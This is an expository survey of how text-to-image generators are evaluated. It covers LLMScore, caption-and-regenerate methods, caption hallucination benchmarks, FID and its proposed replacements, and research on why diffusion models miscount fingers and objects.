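A language model can recognise that "beneath a blue chair" and "under the chair" describe the same place. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the metric *LLMScore* on that ability, and also tried to give the language model more than a one-line caption. Their method has four steps.

1. BLIP-2 writes one sentence about the whole image, and the program adds the image's resolution.
2. GRiT, a model that finds objects and describes each one separately, produces a list of objects, each with a short description and the coordinates of a box around it.
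3. GPT-4 merges the two into a single description covering number, shape, colour, size, position, material and relations.
4. GPT-4 compares this description with the prompt, gives a score and explains it in a paragraph.

GPT-4 never receives the image. To make its scores more consistent, Lu and colleagues have it count the objects in the prompt (X1), the objects that match (X2), the attributes in the prompt (Y1) and the attributes that match (Y2). The score is then

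(X2/X1)/2 + (Y2/Y1)/2.

In the picture with no key, three of the four objects match the prompt. If only colours count as attributes, all three colours match, so the score is 0.375 + 0.5 = 0.875. With the key present and two colours swapped, the score is 0.5 + 0.167 = 0.667. An added vase changes neither score, since the formula only counts what the prompt mentions. A different instruction tells GPT-4 to count the errors in the image. The human raters who did the same task counted unrequested objects as errors, so by their rules the picture with a vase and no key has two errors.

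Lu and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL·E 2. For prompts that join two coloured objects, such as "A red book and a yellow vase", LLMScore's τ with people's overall ratings was 0.49 for Stable Diffusion and 0.52 for DALL·E. CLIP's was 0.17 and roughly zero. A version of BLIP-2 that processes the image and prompt together reached 0.41 and 0.38. Much of the improvement over CLIP was therefore available without captioning. LLMScore did worse at counting errors, with 0.38 and 0.29 on the same prompts.

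Most of LLMScore's strength seems to come from having GPT-4 compare the description with the prompt. On a more general set of prompts, scoring GPT-4's merged descriptions with METEOR, which counts matching words, gave an average correlation of only 0.03 with people's ratings. When GPT-4 did the comparison as well, the correlation was 0.28.

### Regenerating the image from its caption

Caption-and-compare goes from text to image and back to text. *Visual Fact Checker* (Ge, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) judges captions by going from image to text and back to image. A model captions an image, and a text-to-image model generates a new image from the caption. The CLIP-Image-Score is the cosine between the CLIP embeddings of the two images. Anything the caption leaves out will probably be missing from the new image, and anything it adds will probably appear there. In one example, the captioner LLaVA-1.5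 mentioned "several other people in the background" of a picture that had none, and the regenerated image included them.

Regenerating a picture from its caption and comparing the two pictures tests the caption, not the original generator. If the prompt asks for a vase and a key but the picture has no key, an accurate caption leaves out the key and so does the regenerated picture. The score is then high even though the original picture fails its prompt. A lower cosine may also come from errors in the caption, the second generator or its random seed. And because the final comparison uses one embedding per image, it is likely to be as insensitive to a small key as CLIPScore is.

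### Visible things that captions leave out

As a hypothetical example, suppose a generator draws the key in 80 of 100 pictures. If the captioner mentions a visible key 40% of the time, it mentions the key in 32 of those 80 pictures, and the metric wrongly marks the other 48 as omissions. If the captioner also reports a key in 10% of the pictures without one, it mentions a key in 2 of the remaining 20.

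A mention of the key is then good evidence that the picture contains one, since 32 of 34 mentions are correct. But only 18 of the 66 pictures that the metric marks as lacking a key actually lack one. The metric also shrinks differences between generators. If one draws the key 90% of the time and another 70%, their scores are 37% and 31%.

In *What Is a Good Caption?*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured how often captions include a given detail, which helps us judge how realistic 40% is. For most kinds of detail, they picked one at random from each image, had people check it, and asked GPT-4 Turbo whether a model's caption described it correctly, described it wrongly or didn't mention it. Recall below is the share of all these details that the captions get right, and precision is the share of mentioned details that they get right.

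| Detail | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o precision | Gemini 1.5 Pro recall | Gemini 1.5 Pro precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object | 83.8% | 87.3% | 86.3% | 89.8% |
| Colour | 64.7% | 88.0% | 67.7% | 88.0% |
| Spatial relation | 55.7% | 90.4% | 61.3% | 88.8% |
| Number of objects | 30.0% | 67.4% | 40.0% | 72.4% |

So 40% is too pessimistic for an average object, though perhaps not for a small one in shadow, and it is about right for a count. At Gemini's rates, a caption of a perfect cat picture would contain about 73% of the ten atoms on average. If each atom appeared independently of the others, the caption would contain all ten only 4% of the time. The main subjects of a simple picture surely do better than randomly chosen details, but a test that requires a free caption to contain every atom will still reject many correct images.

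The captioner could often have supplied the detail it left out. Liu and colleagues also asked the models about the same details directly. Averaged over all kinds of detail, including some from videos, GPT-4o's captions missed or misdescribed 31.3% of the details it got right when asked. The figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro was 25.2%. Those omissions come from the open-ended request, not from poor vision.

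Both models date from 2024. Captions have improved since, but models still leave out things they can recognise. *CaptionQA* (2025) had a language model answer about 50 questions per image from the caption alone. Models with nearly identical scores on standard image-question tests scored up to 32% lower on caption usefulness. *CapProbe* (2026), which also checks each caption with many questions, found that no captioner led on both coverage and conciseness. In a similar example from *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), the caption "a cat sitting on a table near a lamp" is correct but leaves out the cat's markings, a notebook and the grain of the wood.

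Asking for a longer caption may not help. In Kapur and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini's longer descriptions identified the right photograph no better than its shorter ones, and telling the model to be as concise as possible slightly improved its descriptions. Repeating the request also has limits. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found that errors about particular objects recur across calls to the same model, even in the newest models it tested. Captioning a close-up of part of the image, or using a second model, can supply details that the first caption lacked. To check for the key, captioning the area under the chair separately would probably help more than captioning the whole picture five times.

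### Details that captions get wrong

Captioners also report things that aren't there. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people check captions sentence by sentence. GPT-5 made an error in 6.5% of its sentences and Gemini 3 Pro in 7.6%, compared with 26.6% for an open captioner from 2023. Both newer models wrote about five sentences per image, so if errors fall independently, between a quarter and a third of their captions contain at least one. For many models the most common errors concerned attributes, which can make a correct picture look like a misbinding, for example when the caption calls the red collar blue.

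Some of these errors probably occur because the captioner describes what usually appears in such a scene. Saito and colleagues paired sentences with randomly chosen images, so that the images would give little help, and measured the probability that the language model inside Llama 4 assigned to each sentence. The wrong sentences were more probable on average than the correct ones. A captioner may therefore mention a fork beside a plate when the generator has left the fork out, and the metric will miss the omission. A key under a chair is less predictable, so a captioner that works from the image alone is less likely to add one. The risk is likely to be higher if the captioner's instructions include the prompt.

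Ge and colleagues try to remove such additions before anyone uses the caption. Two captioners each describe the image, and a language model merges the descriptions and lists the objects in them. An object detector then searches the image for each object, and the language model deletes from the caption any that the detector doesn't find. This can remove an invented key but can't restore a real key that both captioners left out.

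*AlignBench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, November 2025) tests whether a vision-language model can catch the remaining errors by checking the caption against the picture. Most of its roughly 89,000 sentences come from six captioning models describing real images. The rest come from the prompts given to two image generators, so for those images the test compares picture and prompt directly. Annotators marked each sentence as correct or incorrect, then marked the wrong words and the type of error.

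Each model saw one image and one sentence at a time and rated the match from 0 to 100. The benchmark reports AUROC, the probability that a correct sentence gets a higher rating than an incorrect one, where 50% is chance. GPT-5 had the best average, 81.2%, but it scored 85.4% on captions from the weakest captioner and only 72.3% on GPT-4o's. As image generators improve, their remaining errors also get harder to detect. GPT-5 scored 84.9% on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 72.0% on those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1. On the newer generators added in *HalDec-Bench*, the team's later and larger version of the benchmark, it scored 70.0% for GPT Image 1.5 and 67.4% for Gemini 3 Pro Image.

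Locating the error is harder still. The researchers told the models that a sentence was wrong and asked which words were wrong. The best of the four models tested, the larger Llama 4, had an average precision of 24.2%, and its selections overlapped with the annotators' by 19.6%. The figures were 12.0% and 9.3% on images from GPT Image 1. The four models did not include GPT-5, and a perfect score isn't a realistic target because people also disagree about where a wrong phrase begins and ends. Still, a judge may correctly reject a sentence without showing a developer whether the key, the collar or the chair is the problem.

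Using the same model to write and check captions makes the check less reliable. GPT-4o's AUROC was 75.8% on the weakest captioner's sentences and 58.2% on its own. Gemini 3 Pro was the best detector in *HalDec-Bench* on average, but it scored only 54.2% on its own captions. Self-preference can't fully explain Gemini's low score, since no other detector exceeded 62.2% on those captions, but a separate model is still the safer choice for checking.

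### What an open description can find

The main advantage of captioning is that it starts from the image. A captioner may well mention the vase, which questions drawn from the cat prompt would not cover. Hartwig and colleagues point out that the image and the prompt can each contain things the other lacks, so starting from the image gives a different result from starting from the prompt.

A program can look for invented details by listing everything in the caption that has no counterpart in the prompt. For the cat picture, the list might be "vase, wooden floor, whiskers, window". The method still needs a way to tell that the prompt implies the whiskers but not the vase, and the caption may have left out the vase. But each entry is specific enough to check against the image, and the list shows readers why the picture scored poorly, which a cosine similarity of 0.28 doesn't.

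## What does FID measure, and what can it not see?

Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. Unlike CLIPScore and caption-based metrics, which compare a picture with its prompt, it uses no text. It dates from 2017 and is still the dominant score for image generators, according to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026). A low FID means that the generated pictures, as a group, have much the same statistics as the real ones. FID doesn't score individual pictures, and it may hardly change when a model gets a small detail wrong, even if the model does so often.

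### From two sets of pictures to one number

To calculate FID for a text-to-image model, developers usually take 30,000 photographs from COCO and generate pictures from their captions. A network called Inception-v3 converts every picture, real or generated, into 2,048 numbers called features. The program then computes the mean of each feature over the real set, which gives a list μ_r, and a covariance matrix Σ_r, which records how much each feature varies and how it varies together with the others. The generated set gives μ_g and Σ_g in the same way, and

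FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½).

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The second measures how much the two sets differ in spread, where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. A lower FID is better, and it is zero only when the two sets have identical means and covariances.

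FID doesn't use the prompts once the pictures have been generated. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that draws a dog for every cat prompt and a cat for every dog prompt. Suppose half the prompts are for cats and half for dogs, and a single feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The real and generated sets then both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so FID is zero although every generated picture is wrong. FID also can't be calculated for a single picture, because a covariance has to be estimated from many.

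### A sixth finger on one hand in ten

Suppose a generator draws a sixth finger on 10% of hands, its pictures otherwise match the real ones, and only one feature responds to the extra finger. In real pictures of hands, this feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a sixth finger raises its value by one standard deviation. The generated mean is then 0.1, so the mean term is 0.1² = 0.010. Mixing normal and six-fingered hands raises the variance to 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.09, so the spread term is (√1.09 − 1)² ≈ 0.002. Together, these terms raise FID by about 0.012.

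Published FIDs differ by whole points. *TRIG* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares ImageNet generators with FIDs from 1.48 to 6.90. Rarer errors are even harder to detect, because both terms of FID shrink with roughly the square of the error rate. If 1% of the hands had a sixth finger, FID would rise by only about 0.0001.

This is only an illustration, since a real sixth finger might shift many features or none. Researchers have had to measure FID's correlation with counting hallucinations on data where the true counts are known.

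### Features made for sorting photographs

Inception-v3 was trained to sort about a million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking FID* that each of those photographs has only one prominent object, whereas a prompt can ask for a cat, a collar, a chair and a key.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, made heatmaps of the image regions that most affect FID. With Inception features, these regions were typically not part of the face in portraits, and they centred on a single object in bedrooms. A generator can also lower its FID by matching ImageNet-like features without producing better images. *BRICS* (2023) reports that Projected GAN had the best FID of the methods compared but the worst score with CLIP features.

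Pooling loses further detail. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that most encoders average each feature over all positions in the image. Inception's last grid is 8 by 8, so a response in only one square adds a sixty-fourth of its strength to the average. The average also doesn't record where the response occurred.

Critics disagree about which details Inception's features keep. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, say that classifiers favour texture over shape and so tend to ignore misshapen limbs. Xu and colleagues found that suppressing fine texture had little effect on Inception's features. Both may be right, since a classifier can recognise a cat by its fur and still ignore the fur's finest texture.

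### The Gaussian assumption and the size of the sample

A mean and a covariance fully describe a set of features only if the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions. Jayasumana and colleagues applied three standard tests to the Inception features of 30,000 COCO pictures, and all three firmly rejected a Gaussian distribution. In their toy example, one cloud of points splits into four clusters that move further apart while the overall mean and covariance stay fixed, so the Fréchet distance to the original cloud stays at zero.

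In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started with 512 images of noise and adjusted them until their Inception mean and covariance matched those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 real photographs that weren't in the reference set.

The real photographs scored so badly because the sample was small. Each covariance matrix has about four million entries, and errors in estimating them push FID up. In another of Chen's tests, the FID between two sets of real pictures fell from 24.3 with 2,000 pictures per set to 1.99 with 25,000. Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 pictures for a reliable estimate. They add that the size of this bias depends on the generator, so the sample size can change which model ranks first.

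Otani and colleagues note that resizing and compression also cause large variations in FID, though they hardly affect how good a picture looks. Careful resizing removes that source of error, but Jayasumana and colleagues used it and still found the other faults.

### Where people disagree with FID

Otani and colleagues compared four early generators on COCO captions using both FID and CLIPScore, which was higher for some generated images than for photographs. People also rated how real each picture looked on a scale from 1 to 5.

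| Generator | FID (lower is better) | Human rating of realism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CogView2 | 29.57 | 2.19 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 32.19 | 3.09 |
| LAFITE | 34.46 | 1.77 |
| GLIDE | 39.80 | 2.56 |

People ranked CogView2 third even though it had the best FID, and ranked GLIDE second even though it had the worst. Otani and colleagues observed more irregular textures in CogView2's images than in Stable Diffusion's, which FID did not capture.

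Stein and colleagues found the same problem in a much larger study, which covered 41 models instead of four. They collected 207,000 judgments from more than 1,000 people, who saw one picture at a time and decided whether it was real or generated. The models were trained on four datasets, and diffusion models fooled people most often on three of them and matched the best models on the fourth, which consisted of faces. Yet FID often gave better scores to GANs, an older kind of generator trained against a second network that learns to detect its fakes. FID rewards variety as well as realism, but a separate measure of diversity ruled out lack of variety as the reason for the diffusion models' worse scores.

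Podell, English and colleagues (2024), in *FID Assessment of Generative Text-Image Foundation Models*, report a similar result for their own model, SDXL. On 10,000 COCO captions, it had a worse FID than two earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, although people clearly preferred its pictures. Developers have a reason to dismiss a score on which their model does badly, but Jayasumana and colleagues got the same kind of result in a controlled test. They stopped a generator called Muse before it had finished refining its pictures, and compared the results with finished pictures from the same seeds. Raters preferred the finished version for 92.5% of the prompts, but its FID was worse, at 21.40 against 18.42 for the unfinished version.

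Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, offer a partial explanation. They split the FID of 14.6 between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and COCO into contributions from separate directions in feature space. One direction accounted for 24.0% of the distance, and the next two for only 3.8% and 2.5%. To interpret the largest one, they compared it with directions for 24 photographic concepts, such as brightness and crowd density. The best match was simplicity of composition, which runs from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single subject. The generated pictures were simpler than the photographs. Taking more denoising steps improved their scores on ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, but also made them even simpler. FID rose as a result, and two thirds of the rise lay along this direction.

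FID can therefore detect missing objects when a generator leaves out so many that its pictures become simpler overall. But COCO photographs contain many things that their captions don't mention. FID can't distinguish a missing key that was in the prompt from a missing vase that wasn't. Adding vases that weren't in the prompt might even improve the score by making the pictures more like ordinary cluttered rooms.

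At low values, FID no longer shows how far the best generators fall short of real photographs. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* reports that recent ImageNet generators have better FIDs than real validation photographs, but that even the strongest score far worse than the photographs when the distance is averaged over six sets of features instead of one. Developers can also train generators directly on a Fréchet distance. *AdvFD* (2026) describes "Fréchet hacking", in which such training leaves mismatches that the fixed encoders do not detect.

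### Would a replacement notice the key?

Most proposed replacements change the features, the distance or both. Stein and colleagues recommend keeping the Fréchet distance but taking the features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. Rankings based on DINOv2 agreed much better with people's judgments of realism. Its heatmaps covered both the main objects and the overall structure of the image, while CLIP's concentrated on a few main objects. Either encoder may respond more to the key than Inception does, but the distance still doesn't use the prompt and averages over the whole set.

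Jayasumana and colleagues' own metric, CMMD, replaces both parts. It uses CLIP embeddings and a distance called maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are embeddings of real pictures, y and y′ are embeddings of generated ones, E is the average over pairs, and k measures how close two embeddings are. If the two sets match, pictures are as close to members of the other set as to members of their own, and the result is zero. CMMD assumes no Gaussian shape and gives stable values for small samples.

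CMMD also correctly preferred the finished Muse pictures, but this comparison didn't test for omissions, because Jayasumana and colleagues used the same seeds for both versions so that the content would match and only the quality would differ. CMMD doesn't use the prompt, and it inherits CLIP's weakness with small objects away from the centre. *M3-Score* (2026) adds that CLIP embeddings lack the anatomical knowledge needed to judge medical images.

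Koo and colleagues bring the prompt back in. Their conditional Fréchet distance, cFreD, in effect applies the FID formula to the real and generated pictures for each prompt x and averages the results:

cFreD = E_x[‖μ_r|x − μ_g|x‖² + Tr(Σ_r|x + Σ_g|x − 2(Σ_r|x Σ_g|x)^½)].

For the generator that swaps cats and dogs, the two means for every prompt differ by 2 (1 and −1), so cFreD is 2² = 4, while FID was 0. A dataset usually has only one real picture per prompt, so the program can't compute the means and covariances for each prompt directly. It estimates them from how image features vary with text embeddings across the dataset.

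This should make cFreD more sensitive to a missing key. Suppose one prompt in a thousand asks for a key, the generator always leaves it out, and a key would have raised one unit-variance feature by one standard deviation. FID rises by about one millionth because it grows with the square of the error rate. If the text embedding clearly marks the word "key", cFreD rises by a thousandth because it grows with the error rate itself. That is still tiny compared with the differences between models, whose scores ranged from 9.49 to 10.76 in one of Koo and colleagues' tests.

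In that test, Koo and colleagues used each metric to rank nine generators, most of them newer than those in the earlier studies, and compared the order of each pair with its order on a public leaderboard of human preferences. cFreD matched the leaderboard on 24 of the 36 pairs. FID matched it on 15, the DINOv2 version on 13 and CMMD on 11, all fewer than the 18 expected from guessing. The comparison is rough because the metrics scored pictures made from COCO captions, while the leaderboard votes were on other pictures.

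Koo and colleagues also report a test on four models in which FID agreed with people almost as well as cFreD did (correlations of 0.70 and 0.73). But the reference images were the generated pictures that people had liked best, so a popular model supplied many of the references for its own evaluation. This probably helped both metrics.

Three metrics from 2026 capture more of how a picture looks up close. Jia and colleagues convert each picture into 128 tokens from a visual vocabulary of 4,096. Their Codebook Histogram Distance compares how often each token, and each pair of neighbouring tokens, occurs in the real and generated sets. Because the tokens must contain enough information to reconstruct the picture, they keep more of its appearance than recognition features do. A missing key would change some of the tokens in one picture, but the distance compares token counts over whole sets.

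Jia and colleagues also trained a second metric, the Code Mixture Model Score, to rate single pictures. They corrupted real photographs in several ways, including swapping fragments to imitate misplaced parts and broken limbs. Such a score might detect a malformed hand, but it would probably not penalize an undamaged picture of a cat on a chair, with or without a key.

The same is true of TRIG, which measures how real textures look. Xu and colleagues built it from a network trained to distinguish real textures from generated ones, and it can also map the suspicious areas in a picture. TRIG revealed large differences that FID did not. A generator called RAR-XXL had nearly the same FID as held-out photographs (1.482 against 1.491), but its TRIG distance was 0.981, against 0.105 for the photographs. TRIG would not flag a vase with realistic textures, or a realistic bare floor where the key should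 be.

None of these metrics counts objects. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) proposes another metric, for generated pictures used to train object detectors. It compares pictures within groups defined by their metadata and adds a penalty for differences in composition, such as the number, size and mix of objects. A set with too few keys could therefore score worse, but the metric still rates the dataset, not the individual picture.

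### What FID is still good for

FID can detect a lack of variety, which checks on single pictures can't. If a model drew the same correct cat for every seed, it would get all ten atoms right each time, but its features would vary too little and its FID would rise. Chen points out that FID doesn't show whether the pictures vary too little or too much. FID can also understate a lack of variety. In Stein and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, GigaGAN had a better FID than most diffusion models, although its diversity was much further from that of the training data.

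FID also rises with simple damage such as blur and random noise, so a sudden jump during training is a useful warning. And it works for generators that take no prompt. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, used it to test whether combining several such diffusion models improves the pictures. Combining them slightly improved the training loss but did not consistently improve FID. Comparisons like this are fairest when every model is scored with the same reference pictures, number of samples and resizing code.

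A stable FID is weak evidence that nothing has got worse. Lee and Kim criticise the habit of accepting a faster sampling method because it matches the old FID. Fewer denoising steps can lower FID while making individual pictures worse, so a faster method could lose details without its FID getting worse.

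## Why do diffusion models get details wrong, and how often when the truth is known?

Nobody knows everything in a commercial generator's training data, so researchers study impossible outputs in small diffusion models trained on data they control, such as photographs of five-fingered hands. Even then, *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that 11% to 16% of the generated pictures clearly showed the wrong number of fingers. The best-tested explanation is that the network blurs the boundaries between separate kinds of training picture. That doesn't explain the missing key, because a cat on a chair with nothing underneath is an ordinary picture. Omissions probably have more to do with how the generator uses the prompt.

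### Landing between clusters

A diffusion model's noise predictions tell the sampler which way to move. At each noise level they are proportional, with the sign reversed, to the score,

s(x) = ∇ log p(x),

which points from a noisy sample x towards places where the data are denser. Aithal and colleagues studied what happens when the data form separate clusters, or modes.

In the simplest experiment by Aithal and colleagues, each "picture" is a single number from one of three narrow bell curves, centred on 1, 2 and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A sample at 1.49 should move towards 1, and a sample at 1.51 towards 2. Without added noise, the formula for two such clusters gives a score, which sets the direction and strength of the push, of about −189 at 1.49 and +189 at 1.51. The network learns a more gradual change between these values, so its push near 1.5 is too weak in either direction.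 A sample can therefore finish there, even though the real data have practically no values near 1.5. Aithal and colleagues call this mode interpolation, in which the model combines two possible outputs, x and y, into an impossible mixture θx + (1 − θ)y.

Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 of these numbers and drew 100 million samples, some of which fell between neighbouring clusters. These samples became rarer with more training data, more denoising steps and wider gaps between clusters, and disappeared when the researchers replaced the network's output with the true score. They give no overall rate for this experiment, but *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* reports about 0.005%, or 52 samples in a million, for a similar set of three clusters.

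The next experiment used 25 clusters in a square grid. Stray samples appeared on the lines between nearest neighbouring clusters but not on the diagonals, and the pattern held when the researchers rotated the grid. *Score-Control* found 1.2% of samples outside the clusters of a comparable grid.

Aithal and colleagues then used small black-and-white pictures with three columns. A triangle could appear only in the first column, a square only in the second and a pentagon only in the third, each with a probability of one half. No training picture had two of the same shape, but about 5% of the generated ones did. Averaging the pixels of a high square and a low square would give two faint squares, but the model drew two solid ones. They therefore argue that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation. In a two-dimensional map of the network's narrowest layer, pictures with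 two squares lay between those with one high square and those with one low square. The map was made with t-SNE, which can distort distances, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments with numbers.

The last experiment used 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. Some of the generated hands had missing fingers, and others had six to eight. The photographs were clean and unobstructed, so bad hands can't be entirely due to the popular explanation that hands in web pictures are often small or half hidden. Nobody knows the true score for photographs of hands, so the researchers could not repeat the check that had removed the errors in the first experiment. They also give no error rate. Of the 128 pictures they sorted manually, 40 had the wrong number of fingers, but they don't describe the selection as random.

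### Warning signs during sampling

At every denoising step, the predicted noise implies a guess at the finished picture, written x̂₀. For a valid sample, this guess soon settles down. For a sample between clusters, it keeps changing, because a small movement near the boundary changes the prediction a lot. Aithal and colleagues turned this into a detector that measures the variance of the guess between two chosen steps T₁ and T₂:

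Hal(x) = (1 / |T₂ − T₁|) Σ (x̂₀⁽ⁱ⁾ − mean of x̂₀)².

With a suitable threshold, the detector removed 95% of the hallucinations among the single numbers and kept 98% of the valid samples. It removed 96% on the grid and 95% on the shapes, keeping 95% of the valid samples in both cases. On hands, it removed 80% of the hallucinations and kept 81% of the valid samples.

A filter like this still discards many good pictures when errors are rare. Of 1,000 pictures of shapes, about 50 would have a repeated shape. The filter would catch 47 or 48 of them and discard as many valid pictures, so only half of the pictures it discarded would have the error. Its performance also depends on which steps it uses. The useful steps were the last 15 for the single numbers, but steps 850 to 700, counting down from 1,000, for the shapes. The filter also needs the model's intermediate guesses, which a user of a commercial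 generator normally can't get.

*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026) tested the detector on 128 generated hands that people had labelled. It separated good hands from bad ones well, but two alternatives did better. One of them, which was slightly better, makes 32 slight changes to the starting noise and measures how much the finished picture varies.

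The other, which was clearly the best, estimates the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the model could vary the picture. The angle and lighting of a valid hand can vary. Sobieski and colleagues think a faulty hand can also vary in illogical ways, such as in its number of fingers. When they used the estimate to steer the last part of sampling, the share of hands that people judged faulty fell from 29.3% to 9.0%. For human faces it fell from 8.2% to 4.2%. The change for animal faces, from 6.9% to 5.9%, was within the margin of error.

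### Is smoothing the cause?

*Score-Control* tested the smoothing explanation by varying the amount of smoothing. Penalizing large network weights and reducing the training data both made the learned score smoother and put more samples between the clusters. The researchers then added a term to the training loss that penalizes overly smooth scores. In a standard diffusion model, this reduced the share of faulty shape pictures from 29.5% to 3.0%, and of faulty playing cards (for example, those with the wrong number of symbols) from 22.4% to 2.3%.

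If changing a suspected cause reduces errors, that is better evidence than a correlation. But the extra loss term usually improved FID too, so part of the gain may come from a generally better model. For hands, the paper gives the unmodified model's error rate as 11% in one comparison and 23% in another, and the new loss lowered it to about 5% in both. The improvement was much smaller for chessboards, which a program can check against the rules. Illegal positions fell from 71% to 56%, and from 11.7% to 9.3% in a model that works on compressed pictures.

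The sampler matters too. DDPM, the original method, adds a little noise after each denoising step, while the faster DDIM adds none. Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, proved that when clusters are well separated, a DDIM path first moves to the line between the two nearest clusters and then along it. Samples on this line drift away from the midpoint, but so slowly when they are close to it that sampling can end before they reach either cluster. DDPM's noise tends to move samples out of this region. In an experiment with nine steps left, DDIM samples got stuck if they started close to the midpoint, within 15% of the length of the gap between clusters. Adding a few DDPM steps helped them escape.

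Ashiq and colleagues present this as a challenge to the smoothing explanation, since their proof assumes the exact score. The challenge is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge, the two samplers have the same overall distribution in theory. With an exact score, correct starting noise and no numerical error, trapped paths must therefore be as rare as real data in the gap, which is almost nonexistent. Numerical error is an unlikely cause, since using more DDIM steps didn't close the difference between the samplers. An imperfect learned score probably puts too many paths near the midpoint, and DDPM's noise then moves some of them away. If so, smoothing and the choice of sampler are parts of the same problem.

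Some smoothing is desirable. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, showed for simple data that a smoothed score lets a model fill in the space between training examples, and suggested that this is where its ability to create new pictures comes from. A model that reproduced only its training examples would avoid counting hallucinations but would be useless. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) also notes that some interpolations are wanted, such as new blends of attributes. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) rejects defining hallucination as departure from the training data, because that definition would also filter out genuine discoveries in scientific uses of these models. This objection is weaker for fingers, because we know how many a hand should have without relying on the training data.

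### Counting shapes, mugs and fingers

Fu and colleagues built three datasets, together called CountHalluSet, in which every training picture obeys a simple rule about number.

- ToyShape has 30,000 pictures of white triangles, squares and pentagons on black. Each picture has at least one shape and at most one of each kind.
- SimObject has 30,000 computer-rendered scenes with a mug, an apple or a clock on a wooden table, under the same rule. Each kind of object comes in ten versions.
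- RealHand has 5,050 photographs of hands, all with exactly five visible fingers.

A generated picture is a counting hallucination if the picture is clear enough for its objects to be counted and any of the counts breaks the rule. A picture of two apples is a counting hallucination, and so is a picture of an empty table. Fu and colleagues record smeared or broken hands separately, as non-counting failures.

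For the shapes and the rendered objects, a network directly counts the items in every picture, since badly damaged pictures are rare. It is more than 99.9% accurate on generated shapes. For hands, a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled pictures first decides whether the hand is clear enough to count, and a detector trained on 2,000 pictures then counts the fingertips. Three people checked the results for 500 random pictures, on which the classifier was right more than 96% of the time and the detector more than 99%. The detector checks only the total, so it misses some impossible hands, such as one with two thumbs and three other fingers.

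The table gives error rates averaged over three random seeds. Fu and colleagues tested DDPM and two fast samplers that add no noise, DPM-Solver-1 (equivalent to DDIM) and the more precise DPM-Solver-2. They report errors as a share of all generated pictures. The last column, calculated here from their figures, gives wrong counts as a share of clear hands.

| Sampler and steps | Shapes | Objects | Hands, wrong count | Hands, broken | Wrong count among clear hands |
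| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPM-Solver-1, 25 | 3.47% | 9.95% | 12.95% | 18.06% | 15.8% |
| DPM-Solver-1, 50 | 2.79% | 9.27% | 13.85% | 12.51% | 15.8% |
| DPM-Solver-1, 100 | 2.32% | 8.90% | 14.55% | 10.63% | 16.3% |
| DPM-Solver-2, 25 | 3.81% | 8.19% | 14.48% | 9.33% | 16.0% |
| DPM-Solver-2, 50 | 2.86% | 7.95% | 15.99% | 7.22% | 17.2% |
| DPM-Solver-2, 100 | 2.24% | 7.89% | 15.43% | 8.94% | 16.9% |
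| DDPM, 1,000 | 0.64% | 4.99% | 10.75% | 2.39% | 11.0% |

DDPM was best throughout, as expected from the analysis by Ashiq and colleagues, but it takes 10 to 40 times as many steps. Fu and colleagues also tried starting from heavily noised training pictures instead of pure noise. That lowered the rate for shapes from 3.47% to 2.43% with DPM-Solver-1 at 25 steps, but hardly changed it for hands (12.95% to 12.71%).

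More steps reduced wrong counts for shapes and objects but mostly increased them for hands. Fu and colleagues suggest that the extra steps overfit local inconsistencies in complex pictures. The last column points to a simpler explanation for much of the increase. With more steps, fewer hands are broken, so more are clear enough to count, including some with the wrong number of fingers. Among clear hands, the error rate hardly changes between fast settings.

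Fu and colleagues also conclude that more complicated objects lead to more counting errors. Their error rates rise from shapes to objects to hands, but the models also differed in design and training. The hand model had a sixth as many training pictures as the others, and the shape model had a different design and was the only one trained from scratch.

### A better FID and more wrong hands

The correct counts in these datasets are known, so Fu and colleagues could test whether FID, the distance between the feature statistics of generated and real pictures, reflects counting errors. Switching from DPM-Solver-1 at 25 steps to DPM-Solver-2 at 50 improved FID on hands, but counting hallucinations, such as hands with four or six fingers, rose from 12.95% to 15.99%.

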